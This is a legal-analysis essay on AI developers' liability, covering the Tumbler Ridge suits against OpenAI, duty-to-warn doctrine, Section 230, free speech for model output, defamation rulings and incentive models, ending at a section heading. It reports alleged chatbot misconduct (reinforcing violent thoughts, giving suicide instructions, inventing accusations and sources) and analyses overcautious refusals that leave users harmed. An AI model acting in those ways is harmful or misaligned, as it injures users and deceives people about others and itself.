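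The largest group of suits over a failure to alert the police concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

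The first lawsuit followed in March. In April, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of negligence and of supplying a defective product. On September 2, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued in California on September 21. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province, too, accuses OpenAI's leaders of rejecting a staff recommendation to notify the police.

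Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, sets out much of what the two sides dispute:

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The claimants' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| First account | OpenAI's systems flagged it, and the company banned it | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Decision not to call the police | The conversations did not meet the company's threshold | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police |
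| Who decided | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, took no part, and public relations played no role | Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |
| Second account | The company learned of it only after the shooting | The company failed to act while she kept using ChatGPT |

The claim about Lehane is the least certain. One complaint makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe something but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim "absolutely false". His denial concerns who made the decision and why, and does not address whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

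That recommendation matters more to the legal claim than Lehane's role. If trained investigators concluded that Van Rootselaar was dangerous, the claimants would not have to prove that the company should have realized it. But someone has to make the final decision, and a manager who weighs a recommendation and rejects it is not careless just because the recommendation turns out to have been right. The claimants would have to show that the manager had bad reasons or applied a bad threshold.

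Altman apologized in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". By apologizing, he acknowledged that OpenAI could have called the police, but not that the law required it to.

According to Lior, OpenAI's threshold in 2025 required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. In April 2026, the company wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI also told the Canadian government that it was strengthening its criteria, according to arcanistzed's Substack essay *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. But the April wording still requires the risk to be imminent. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after OpenAI closed her first account, so someone applying that wording strictly might again decide not to report her.

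The eight months also complicate causation. The police would have had plenty of time to investigate, but the families must prove that an investigation would have prevented the attack. In *Tarasoff*, the police learned of the threat and still released Poddar. The families may have an easier case if they can show that ChatGPT encouraged the violence. One complaint alleges that GPT-4o was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts. That claim would concern harm the developer actively caused, so it would not require a special relationship.

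### California or British Columbia?

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the federal court to dismiss the cases because, it says, they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports OpenAI's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. OpenAI adds that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. The witnesses and records of the shooting are there, but the evidence about why OpenAI gave no warning is presumably in California. No ruling on the motions appears to be public as of early December 2026, and a ruling that the cases belong in British Columbia would not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

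Canadian law also generally doesn't require people to control others. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest drove drunk from a private party and paralyzed a teenager in another car. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts owed her no duty, but it distinguished them from businesses such as taverns, which profit from serving alcohol and do owe a duty to other road users. The families could compare OpenAI to a tavern. OpenAI would answer that alcohol predictably makes drivers dangerous, while a chatbot has no such effect on most people.

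*Smith v. Jones* (1999), another Supreme Court of Canada decision, might help the families show that there was an identifiable victim. A man accused of assault told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer that he planned to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this because there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group. The students of one school could be such a group. However, the case was about permission to disclose, not a duty to disclose.

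Location also affects how much money is at stake. The Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, and adjustments for inflation have since raised the cap to more than C$400,000. A California jury has no such limit in an ordinary injury case.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge how specific Van Rootselaar's messages were. In September, the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If her messages named the school, *Thompson* would be much less of an obstacle in California.

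### The Florida State University and stalking cases

OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn in the case over the shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Bond reports that Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI.

Florida's courts have been skeptical of *Tarasoff*. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), an appeals court refused to impose a duty to warn on a psychiatrist, partly because violence is so hard to predict. The state's legislature has since required psychiatrists to tell the police about certain specific and imminent threats, but that law is for clinicians. A Florida court would have to go well beyond existing law to impose a similar duty on a chatbot company without a statute. The claimants can sue over advice that helped the gunman without relying on such a duty. They need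 it only for the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone, and they would then have to show what the company knew before the shooting.

In a stalking case, a court has ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account closed. Stalking fits *Tarasoff* better than a mass shooting does, because the target is a particular person who can tell the company about the danger herself. Losing an account also harms the user much less than a visit from armed police. But a judge can make such an order to prevent future harm without deciding whether the company should have acted sooner, so the order gives little support to a claim for damages.

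### Lior's argument for a duty

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should impose a narrow duty to protect or warn on chatbot companies. She finds that the duty would in one respect burden these companies less than it burdens therapists. A therapist who warns someone breaks a strict obligation of confidentiality, whereas companies that offer general-purpose chatbots have much weaker obligations to their users.

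The duty would also keep a case within ordinary negligence law. A court would ask what the company knew and how it responded, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a product or how the model produced its replies. For example, the father of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. A jury can understand that allegation without evidence about how Gemini works.

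Lior would impose the duty when a company's automated systems flag a conversation as dangerous. Depending on the danger, the company might restrict the account, contact the police or alert an emergency contact the user had named. The last option would partly address the concern in *Bellah*, because an adult user would have agreed to it in advance.

Her point about confidentiality is weaker than it looks. Many people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, even though the law may protect those conversations poorly. The lack of a legal privilege makes it easier for a company to report users, but it does not reduce the harm of a mistaken report. She also says little about how a court could find a special relationship under a case like *Brown*. Her best answer is that *Tarasoff* itself extended an old category to a new relationship, and courts could do so again.

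### How many reports would be false?

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags someone, if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 will try to kill someone this year unless somebody stops them. The company's software flags 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation, pass on 90% of the real cases to the police, and clear 99% of the false alarms.

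| | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Reported to the police | 89 | About 1,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If the company reported every flag automatically, the police would receive about 100,000 false reports a year and would probably stop reading them. Human review helps greatly, but about 92% of the reports would still concern people who were never going to attack anyone.

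Reviewing 100,000 flagged conversations at fifteen minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly fourteen full-time employees. A large developer could hardly call that expense unreasonable. The police and the innocent people they visit would bear most of the burden.

These figures can go into Judge Hand's comparison of costs. If one correct report in ten stops an attack, the 89 correct reports prevent about nine attacks. At one death per attack and $5 million per death, preventing them is worth about $45 million. If each report costs $10,000 in police time and distress, all 1,089 reports cost about $11 million, so a careful company would make them. But if the reviewers cleared only 90% of the false alarms, there would be about 10,000 false reports costing $100 million, more than the prevented attacks are worth. Reporting breaks even when reviewers clear about 96% of the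 false alarms.

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. Still, they suggest that false alarms are a better argument against automatic reporting than against a duty to have trained people review the worst cases, and that a company cannot defend its threshold well unless it has measured how often its reviewers are wrong. In Tumbler Ridge, the review was already done and OpenAI had to decide what to do about one account, so the one-in-a-thousand figure does not help the company much.

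### Privacy, candor and the incentive not to look

The federal Stored Communications Act already lets a provider give a user's messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". If that law covers chatbots, it protects a company that reports an urgent threat but may not protect one that reports a vague threat about next year. This may partly explain why OpenAI's threshold requires a threat to be imminent. A court that created a broader duty would have to make sure that companies could lawfully comply.

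Lior worries that a broad duty would make companies conduct surveillance for the government. The Fourth Amendment limits only government searches, so a company that searches its own users' messages does not normally violate it. But if the law required the company to search those messages and hand over the results, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the police.

People who need help may also stop asking for it. New parents, for example, often have unwanted thoughts about harming their baby and very rarely act on them. A parent who feared a visit from the police might not mention the thoughts to a chatbot, and would miss any reassurance or referral it could have given. One of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* made a similar argument about therapy.

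Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) provides some evidence for that argument. It compared homicide rates in states that adopted such laws for therapists at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%, possibly because dangerous patients avoided treatment or their therapists avoided them. That effect is surprisingly large for laws that concern only people in therapy, so the estimate warrants caution. The effect might also be smaller for chatbots, because professional treatment may do more to prevent violence than talking to a chatbot does.

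A duty that depends on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to monitor conversations. Lior thinks courts would reject this willful blindness now that the danger is well known. She may be right about a company that switches off its detector after a shooting, but a company that never built one could cite user privacy as an honest reason. Congress has accepted a similar gap for child sexual abuse material, which online providers must report if they discover it but are not required by the statute to search for.

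Goldman told NPR that it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity, and that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them, according to Michigan Public. He also sees these suits as an attempt to regulate speech. That objection is stronger against the claim that ChatGPT reinforced violent thoughts than against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because a call would not have changed ChatGPT's responses.

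### Canada's bill

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that require companies to report violent threats. Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill would require companies to publish their policies and statistics, but not to report particular incidents. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that a company would have to describe any protocol it has for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often it alerts them. The new regulator could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*.

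The bill is stricter about the conversation itself. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously harm someone else, the chatbot service would have to interrupt at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The model would have no discretion to keep talking first. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, similarly requires referrals to crisis services for suicidal users but, as enacted, does not require a company to tell the police about a violent user.

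Even without a duty to report, Bill C-34 could help claimants. DLA Piper warns that the published safety plans could help lawyers prepare class actions. If a company disclosed that it had flagged 10,000 conversations about killing and reported three, a claimant's lawyer would ask about the rest. Privacy advocates have the opposite concern. An Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions asks what will happen if chatbot companies stand between their users and the police while facing vague duties and heavy fines.

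Parliament could still add a duty to report, because the bill was before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that members will consider amendments in the new year and that the minister, who cited Tumbler Ridge in his testimony, says he is open to them. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations.

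## Does choosing what a model says affect immunity and free-speech protection?

A developer has considerable control over what its model says, much as an editor has over a newspaper. In the 1990s, two courts in New York considered whether that kind of control makes an online service more liable for defamation, and the service that exercised less control got the more favorable ruling.

*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned a broadcasting-industry gossip newsletter that an outside firm wrote and posted on CompuServe's network. A competitor sued CompuServe, claiming the newsletter had defamed it. CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter before it appeared, and a federal judge compared the company to a library or newsstand, which is liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a publication is defamatory. CompuServe won because it had no reason to know of the alleged defamation.

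Prodigy, an online service, marketed itself to families. It issued content guidelines, used software to screen for offensive words, and appointed people to remove bad posts. In 1994, an anonymous user wrote on its financial bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state judge held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints.

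Prodigy was therefore worse off for trying to remove harmful material than it would have been if it had ignored it. If courts treated chatbots the same way, a developer that let its model refuse and comment would take on liability that the developer of an unfiltered model avoided. But in both the Prodigy and CompuServe cases, someone else had written the words. No outside firm writes a model's answers, so even the developer of an unfiltered model would struggle to use CompuServe's defense.

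### Section 230 and text written by a model

Congress reversed *Stratton Oakmont* in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that acts in good faith to restrict access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Under this law, Prodigy could have deleted some posts without being liable for the ones it missed.

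Many courts deny the (c)(1) immunity to a service that "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). For example, Roommates.com lost immunity for search tools that filtered housing listings by sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted. Google kept its immunity when a search result misleadingly seemed to link a man to a child indecency case, because Google had only trimmed and reformatted other people's text.

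Most commentators think a model's own sentences fall outside Section 230(c)(1). At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", GZERO Media reports. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, says a company is immune only if it did not contribute to the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026).

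The law professor Jess Miers argued for immunity in 2023, on the grounds that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it and draws its answers from text that other people wrote. Two federal trial courts had accepted a similar argument about search engines' autocomplete suggestions. One reply, in Baughman's *Defamation by chatbot* (2026), is the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also form sentences by rearranging words they have met before, and they can still commit libel. Baughman adds that someone defamed on social media can at least sue the user who wrote the post, whereas someone defamed by a model would have nobody to sue if the developer were immune. She represents the activist Robby Starbuck in his suit against Google, but her argument is still a good one.

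No court appears to have given a developer this immunity for a chatbot's own words. Character.AI did not ask for it in *Garcia*, according to Fortune (2025).

Section 230 could still cover part of a reply. Suppose a user falsely tells a model that his landlord has a conviction for arson and asks for a letter to the other tenants. If the model only rewords his accusation, the falsehood came from him, and the developer can argue that it contributed nothing unlawful. If he instead asks what his landlord has done and the model invents the conviction, the developer's argument is very weak. If the model writes the letter he wanted but adds that the landlord has probably burned other buildings, the developer is responsible for the added comment. A developer that gives its model discretion to comment can therefore lose an immunity it might otherwise have had.

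A developer also has a better claim to immunity when its model quotes a web page and links to it than when the model summarizes the page in its own words. But as Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 immunity, so even a developer with a good claim may first have to go through discovery and perhaps a trial.

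Some people want a new immunity designed for AI. Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around its reasonable safeguards. The Institute for Family Studies warns against repeating what it sees as the mistake of Section 230, in which Congress gave a young industry an immunity that proved almost impossible to correct.

### Could Section 230 protect a refusal?

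Subsection (c)(2) looks more promising for the developer of a model that refuses. Suppose a mother asks how much of a medicine is fatal because her son has just swallowed some. The model misclassifies her question as suicidal and refuses to discuss doses, and her son dies. The developer could argue that it acted in good faith to restrict access to dangerous material.

Baughman thinks (c)(2) assumes that a service is moderating someone else's content. That reading is open to challenge, because only (c)(1) expressly requires the information to come from another person. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit said that a service that lost (c)(1) immunity by helping to develop content could still use (c)(2) if it restricted access to that content.

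A more serious difficulty is that a refusal blocks an answer nobody has written yet, which is hard to call "material". The developer must also consider the material objectionable, which it can plausibly say about suicide methods but not about the signs of a heart attack. If it made its model refuse all medical questions for fear of lawsuits, a court could doubt that Congress meant (c)(2) to cover such self-protection. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit declined to apply (c)(2) to a company that had allegedly blocked a competitor's software to gain an advantage.

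A partial answer would get even less protection from (c)(2). If the model tells the man with chest pain that he probably has indigestion, his family will sue over that statement, and the developer did not restrict access to it. The immunity is therefore most plausible for an open refusal, which seldom creates liability anyway.

Immunity fits better when a model withholds what other people have written, for example by leaving a forum that encourages suicide out of its search results. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) discusses *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a platform did not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate posts. But in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court said that a platform whose AI tools help write an advertisement might be one of its creators, though Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that the court was only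 ruling on a motion to dismiss.

### Editorial choice: protected, but not immune

A developer without immunity can still argue that the First Amendment protects its choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print.

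About two months later, the Third Circuit applied that reasoning against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. The court reasoned that if a platform's selections are its own expression, they are not information from someone else, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation.

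This restores part of the penalty that Congress tried to remove. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as the publisher of other people's content, and selecting content is part of what publishers do. The Second Circuit had already held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, and the Fourth Circuit reached a similar result after *Anderson*, in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025).

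The split matters for a model that picks web pages, but hardly matters for sentences that a model writes, because those are outside Section 230 on almost any view. The court in *Anderson* suggested that TikTok might have kept its immunity if the girl had searched for the video herself. On that view, a developer is more likely to keep its immunity when its model finds a page the user asked for than when it recommends one unprompted.

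*Moody* and *Anderson* can both be right about whose expression a selection is. A newspaper has a constitutional right to publish its articles and can still face a libel suit over them. But a developer that tells one court a reply is its protected speech will have trouble persuading another that the reply was only a machine's output.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In *Garcia*, the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide that also produced the ruling on product status, the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. Judge Conway replied that they had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model are speech, Legal Newsline reports. She was "not prepared" "at this stage" to hold that they are speech, according to the Free Speech Center. She did let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. The case settled before she returned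 to the question of whether those words are speech.

Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett thought that an algorithm that removes posts according to its owners' instructions carries out their editorial choice. She was less sure that a person makes the choice when owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to decide what is hateful.

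If other judges adopt that distinction, a developer will have a better free-speech argument for output that follows a fixed rule than for output left to the model's discretion. A developer that instructs its model always to reject Holocaust denial is using the model to express its own message. If it instead tells the model to use good judgment, it has a weaker argument that the output is its own speech. The developer could respond that a newspaper owner who lets a columnist decide what to write still has the right to publish the column. A court might reject that comparison because the columnist is a person with rights and the owner can read the column before printing it.

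Scholars disagree too. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot answers. The model has no such rights, and its developer designed it to say almost anything, including things the developer never thought of. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own expression. This argument is stronger for a model with wide discretion than for one whose developer has specified its views in detail.

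Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), arguing that the First Amendment covers what AI models produce. They base this partly on the interests of the people who build the models and partly on the interests of those who use them to learn and to write. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory". Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, also thinks the First Amendment covers chatbot output, and says this "would likely thwart most tort causes of action", including negligence. Claimants would then have to meet the demanding test for incitement to violence.

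Calvert's prediction has some support in older cases about suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a young man who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs. But free-speech defenses have sometimes failed in cases about physical harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to listeners who found its traveling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable for negligence despite its First Amendment defense. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue a publisher after a murderer closely followed its manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of the ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book.

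A chatbot that discusses despair in general terms is closer to the song, while one that gives a particular person instructions for suicide, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did, is closer to the manual. The parents would still have to address the manual publisher's unusual concession about intent. Advice about chest pain would probably get little constitutional protection, because the First Amendment has never stopped patients from suing doctors over bad advice. So even if courts decide that chatbot output is speech, many claims over physical harm could survive.

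### Facts about people: *Starbuck v. Google*

Defamation law already has rules for balancing free speech against injury, and courts have begun to apply them to AI models. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on July 24, 2026, to dismiss Starbuck's suit. Starbuck lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man in the leg. He says the tools also invented sources for their claims.

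Judge Adams found that Starbuck had alleged enough under the ordinary rules of defamation. She did not decide whether a model can defame someone, because Google accepted for purposes of the motion that it can. She did not mention Section 230 in her opinion.

Both sides treat him as a public figure for now, so he must eventually prove actual malice. A model has no state of mind for this purpose, so he must prove actual malice by the people at Google responsible for the statements. His best evidence is his earlier complaints. He posted about false statements by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in 2023, and his letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before all 22 statements. If the people responsible read those letters and did nothing, he could have the kind of evidence that was missing in *Walters*, the defamation suit that OpenAI won. Adams has not decided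 the effect of Google's disclaimers, because she had no evidence of what users had seen.

Other parts of his case rest on what the chatbot said about itself. It allegedly admitted that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams allowed these allegations because, at this stage, a claim in Delaware only has to be conceivable. They are unlikely to survive discovery without other evidence. A language model does not normally have access to records of other users' conversations, so it may well have invented the number along with the accusations.

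Before anyone complains, a developer can honestly say that no employee knew what the model would tell people about Starbuck. After a complaint, the developer needs to respond, and the firmest response is a fixed rule that blocks answers about him. That rule would also suppress true information about a public figure, and perhaps about other people with the same name. The developer could instead make the model search for sources before it says anything about him, and state only what they support.

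### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

The Regional Court of Munich I has gone further and treated an AI summary as Google's own statement, in a judgment issued on May 28 (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing company and its subsidiary. When someone searched for the company's shop with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, an AI Overview appeared above the links. It began with "Yes", said the company was known for dubious practices such as tricking people into subscriptions, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The overview had confused the claimants with unrelated businesses.

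Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages usually has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. The court gave several reasons for denying Google that privilege:

- The overview used its own words and structure, and it answered the question instead of listing pages.
- It made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Only Google could influence the system's algorithms.
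- People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.

Google argued that users know they should check AI summaries against the links. The court replied that speakers are still responsible for false statements that listeners could have checked, and that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to verify it. It also worried that victims would have no remedy, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims. The court banned most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

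The judges classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a statement of fact. They banned it anyway because it rested on a false connection to other companies. The court accepted that Google can invoke freedom of expression, but gave that freedom less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody had formed it as a conviction. It found that the claimants' interests outweighed Google's freedom of expression in this case. ASIS International overstates the ruling when it reports that AI statements have no free-speech protection under it.

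The decision is an interim injunction, not an award of damages, and Google has said it will appeal. German courts also disagree with one another. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees them converging on liability, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm ruling may go to the Federal Court of Justice. However, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) reports that four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial communication. The court thought users understand that the summaries draw on other people's websites. The two results can coexist because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, but the courts see the summaries differently.

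In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the Munich ruling. They compare an AI summary to an article by a human writer, for which a publisher would be liable. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on a 10% error rate and more than five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because many searches produce no summary, and they say themselves that most errors do no harm. They would accept the loss of services that cannot survive liability. That loss is easier to accept for search summaries, which sit above a list of links, than for a chatbot that someone consults because no doctor is available.

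### A neutral model or one with opinions

Making a model neutral does little to give its developer immunity, because the model generates the words either way. A neutral tone also doesn't help if the facts are wrong. If a man was never convicted of fraud, "He was convicted of fraud in 2019" creates a much greater legal risk for the developer than "I wouldn't trust him with my savings", even though it sounds more neutral.

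American law protects opinions unless they imply false facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). The statement "I think he's a crook" may imply knowledge of a crime. But if a model links to two court judgments against a builder, describes them correctly and then says it would hire someone else, the reader can check the basis for that opinion. In the Munich case, too, the opinion was not protected because it relied on false facts. A developer that wants its model to comment on people should therefore give it more freedom to offer opinions than to state facts, and require a source for anything damaging.

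The developer also has to decide how much to specify the opinions its model expresses. If it writes them into its behavior policy, it has a stronger claim that they are its own protected speech, but a claimant can more easily attribute them to the company's management. If it leaves them to the model, its employees are less likely to have known that a particular statement was false. That helps the developer in a defamation suit by a public figure, who must prove actual malice. It helps much less in a negligence suit over physical harm, where the plaintiffs can ask why the developer released a model without knowing what it would say.

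## What does each liability rule encourage developers to build?

A developer that wanted only to minimize what it pays in lawsuits would compare the cost of letting its model answer risky questions with the cost of making it refuse. In either case, its expected liability is

injuries × loss per injury × share of the loss that the developer has to pay

A developer pays only a small share of victims' losses if few victims sue, if those who sue usually lose, or if courts award less than the full loss. The share is usually smaller when the harm comes from something the model failed to do than from something it did, because a refusal seldom breaches a duty or leads to a lawsuit.

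Suppose a model receives many questions about chest pain in a year. If it answers them, its mistakes injure 10 people. If it refuses, 40 people are injured because they didn't get a good answer that would have sent them to hospital. Each injury causes a loss of $1 million. The developer has to pay half of the losses from wrong answers but only a twentieth of those from refusals.

| | Injuries | Total loss | Developer's share | Developer pays |
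|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Refuse | 40 | $40 million | 5% | $2 million |

Refusing saves the developer $3 million but causes $30 million more harm. The developer would switch to answering if it had to pay more than 12.5% of the $40 million in losses from refusals, because refusing would then cost it more than the $5 million it pays for answering. Refusing injures four times as many people as answering here, so it stays cheaper for the developer until the share of losses it pays for refusals reaches a quarter of the share it pays for answers.

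Courts could produce the same switch by making developers pay less for wrong answers. If the commission share fell below 20%, answering would cost less than $2 million. But the developer would then have less reason to make its answers accurate.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the business a developer loses when its chatbot refuses too often. If the developer expected that loss to exceed $3 million, it would let the model answer despite the lawsuits.

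The same reasoning applies to warnings and referrals. In the earlier chest pain example, if the model already catches 90% of emergencies by asking questions, a fixed rule of sending everyone to hospital costs users another $1,600 per conversation and prevents only $500 of harm. A developer that pays for half the harm from missed emergencies would still save $250 per conversation by adopting the rule, and it would pay almost nothing for needless hospital trips because hardly anyone sues over them.

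### How other rules change the choice

The developer now has a third option, which is to spend $1 million on better testing and training. This reduces the injuries caused by wrong answers from 10 to 6. Judge Hand's test would require the spending, since $1 million prevents $4 million of harm. The table shows the developer's total cost under several rules, in millions of dollars. The shares stay at 50% and 5% unless a rule changes them.

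| Rule | Answer without extra care | Answer carefully | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 | 4 | 2 | Refuse |
| Strict liability for wrong answers and refusals | 10 | 7 | 40 | Answer carefully |
| Strict liability for wrong answers only | 10 | 7 | 2 | Refuse |
| Negligence, with careful answering as a defense | 5 | 1 | 2 | Answer carefully |
| Professional standard, if most developers refuse | 5 | 4 | 0 | Refuse |
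| Professional standard, if most developers answer carefully | 5 | 1 | 2 | Answer carefully |

Strict liability for both kinds of harm makes the developer pay for every loss in full, however careful it was. Answering carefully then costs the developer the least because it does the least harm, and a warning is worth adding only if it prevents injuries. The drawback is that the developer could shut the service down. The same 40 people would come to harm, but the developer would owe them nothing. If the service earned less than $7 million, the developer would be better off closing it, even though the careful model reduces injuries by 34.

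No American court appears to have imposed strict liability for a refusal, so a more realistic rule would impose it only for wrong answers. That rule would make refusing even more attractive than in the starting example, because careful answering would cost $5 million more than refusing, instead of $2 million more.

Strict liability also works poorly when a disaster could cost more than the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a powerful model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, but one catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, precautions might persuade a jury that the company was not at fault. Ramakrishnan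 adds that the company's lawyers can use this argument to persuade its leaders to support precautions.

In the example, negligence favors careful answering because the careful developer owes nothing for the six remaining injuries, but this depends on courts recognizing that the developer was careful. If they wrongly made a careful developer pay for more than one in six of those injuries, refusing would be cheaper again. Such mistakes are probably more likely when a model uses judgment, since jurors will read the transcript that ended in injury and none of the conversations that went well. Developers will probably respond by adding warnings, which they can show to a jury even if users ignore them.

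A professional standard encourages developers to copy one another. If most developers refuse medical questions, one that refuses has followed accepted practice and pays nothing, while one that answers carefully has departed from it and risks liability. If most answer carefully, the incentive is reversed. The rule can therefore preserve a bad practice as easily as a good one. The first company to try something better has the least protection, unless a court treats its approach as one of the schools of thought that Choi describes.

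### What liability did to doctors

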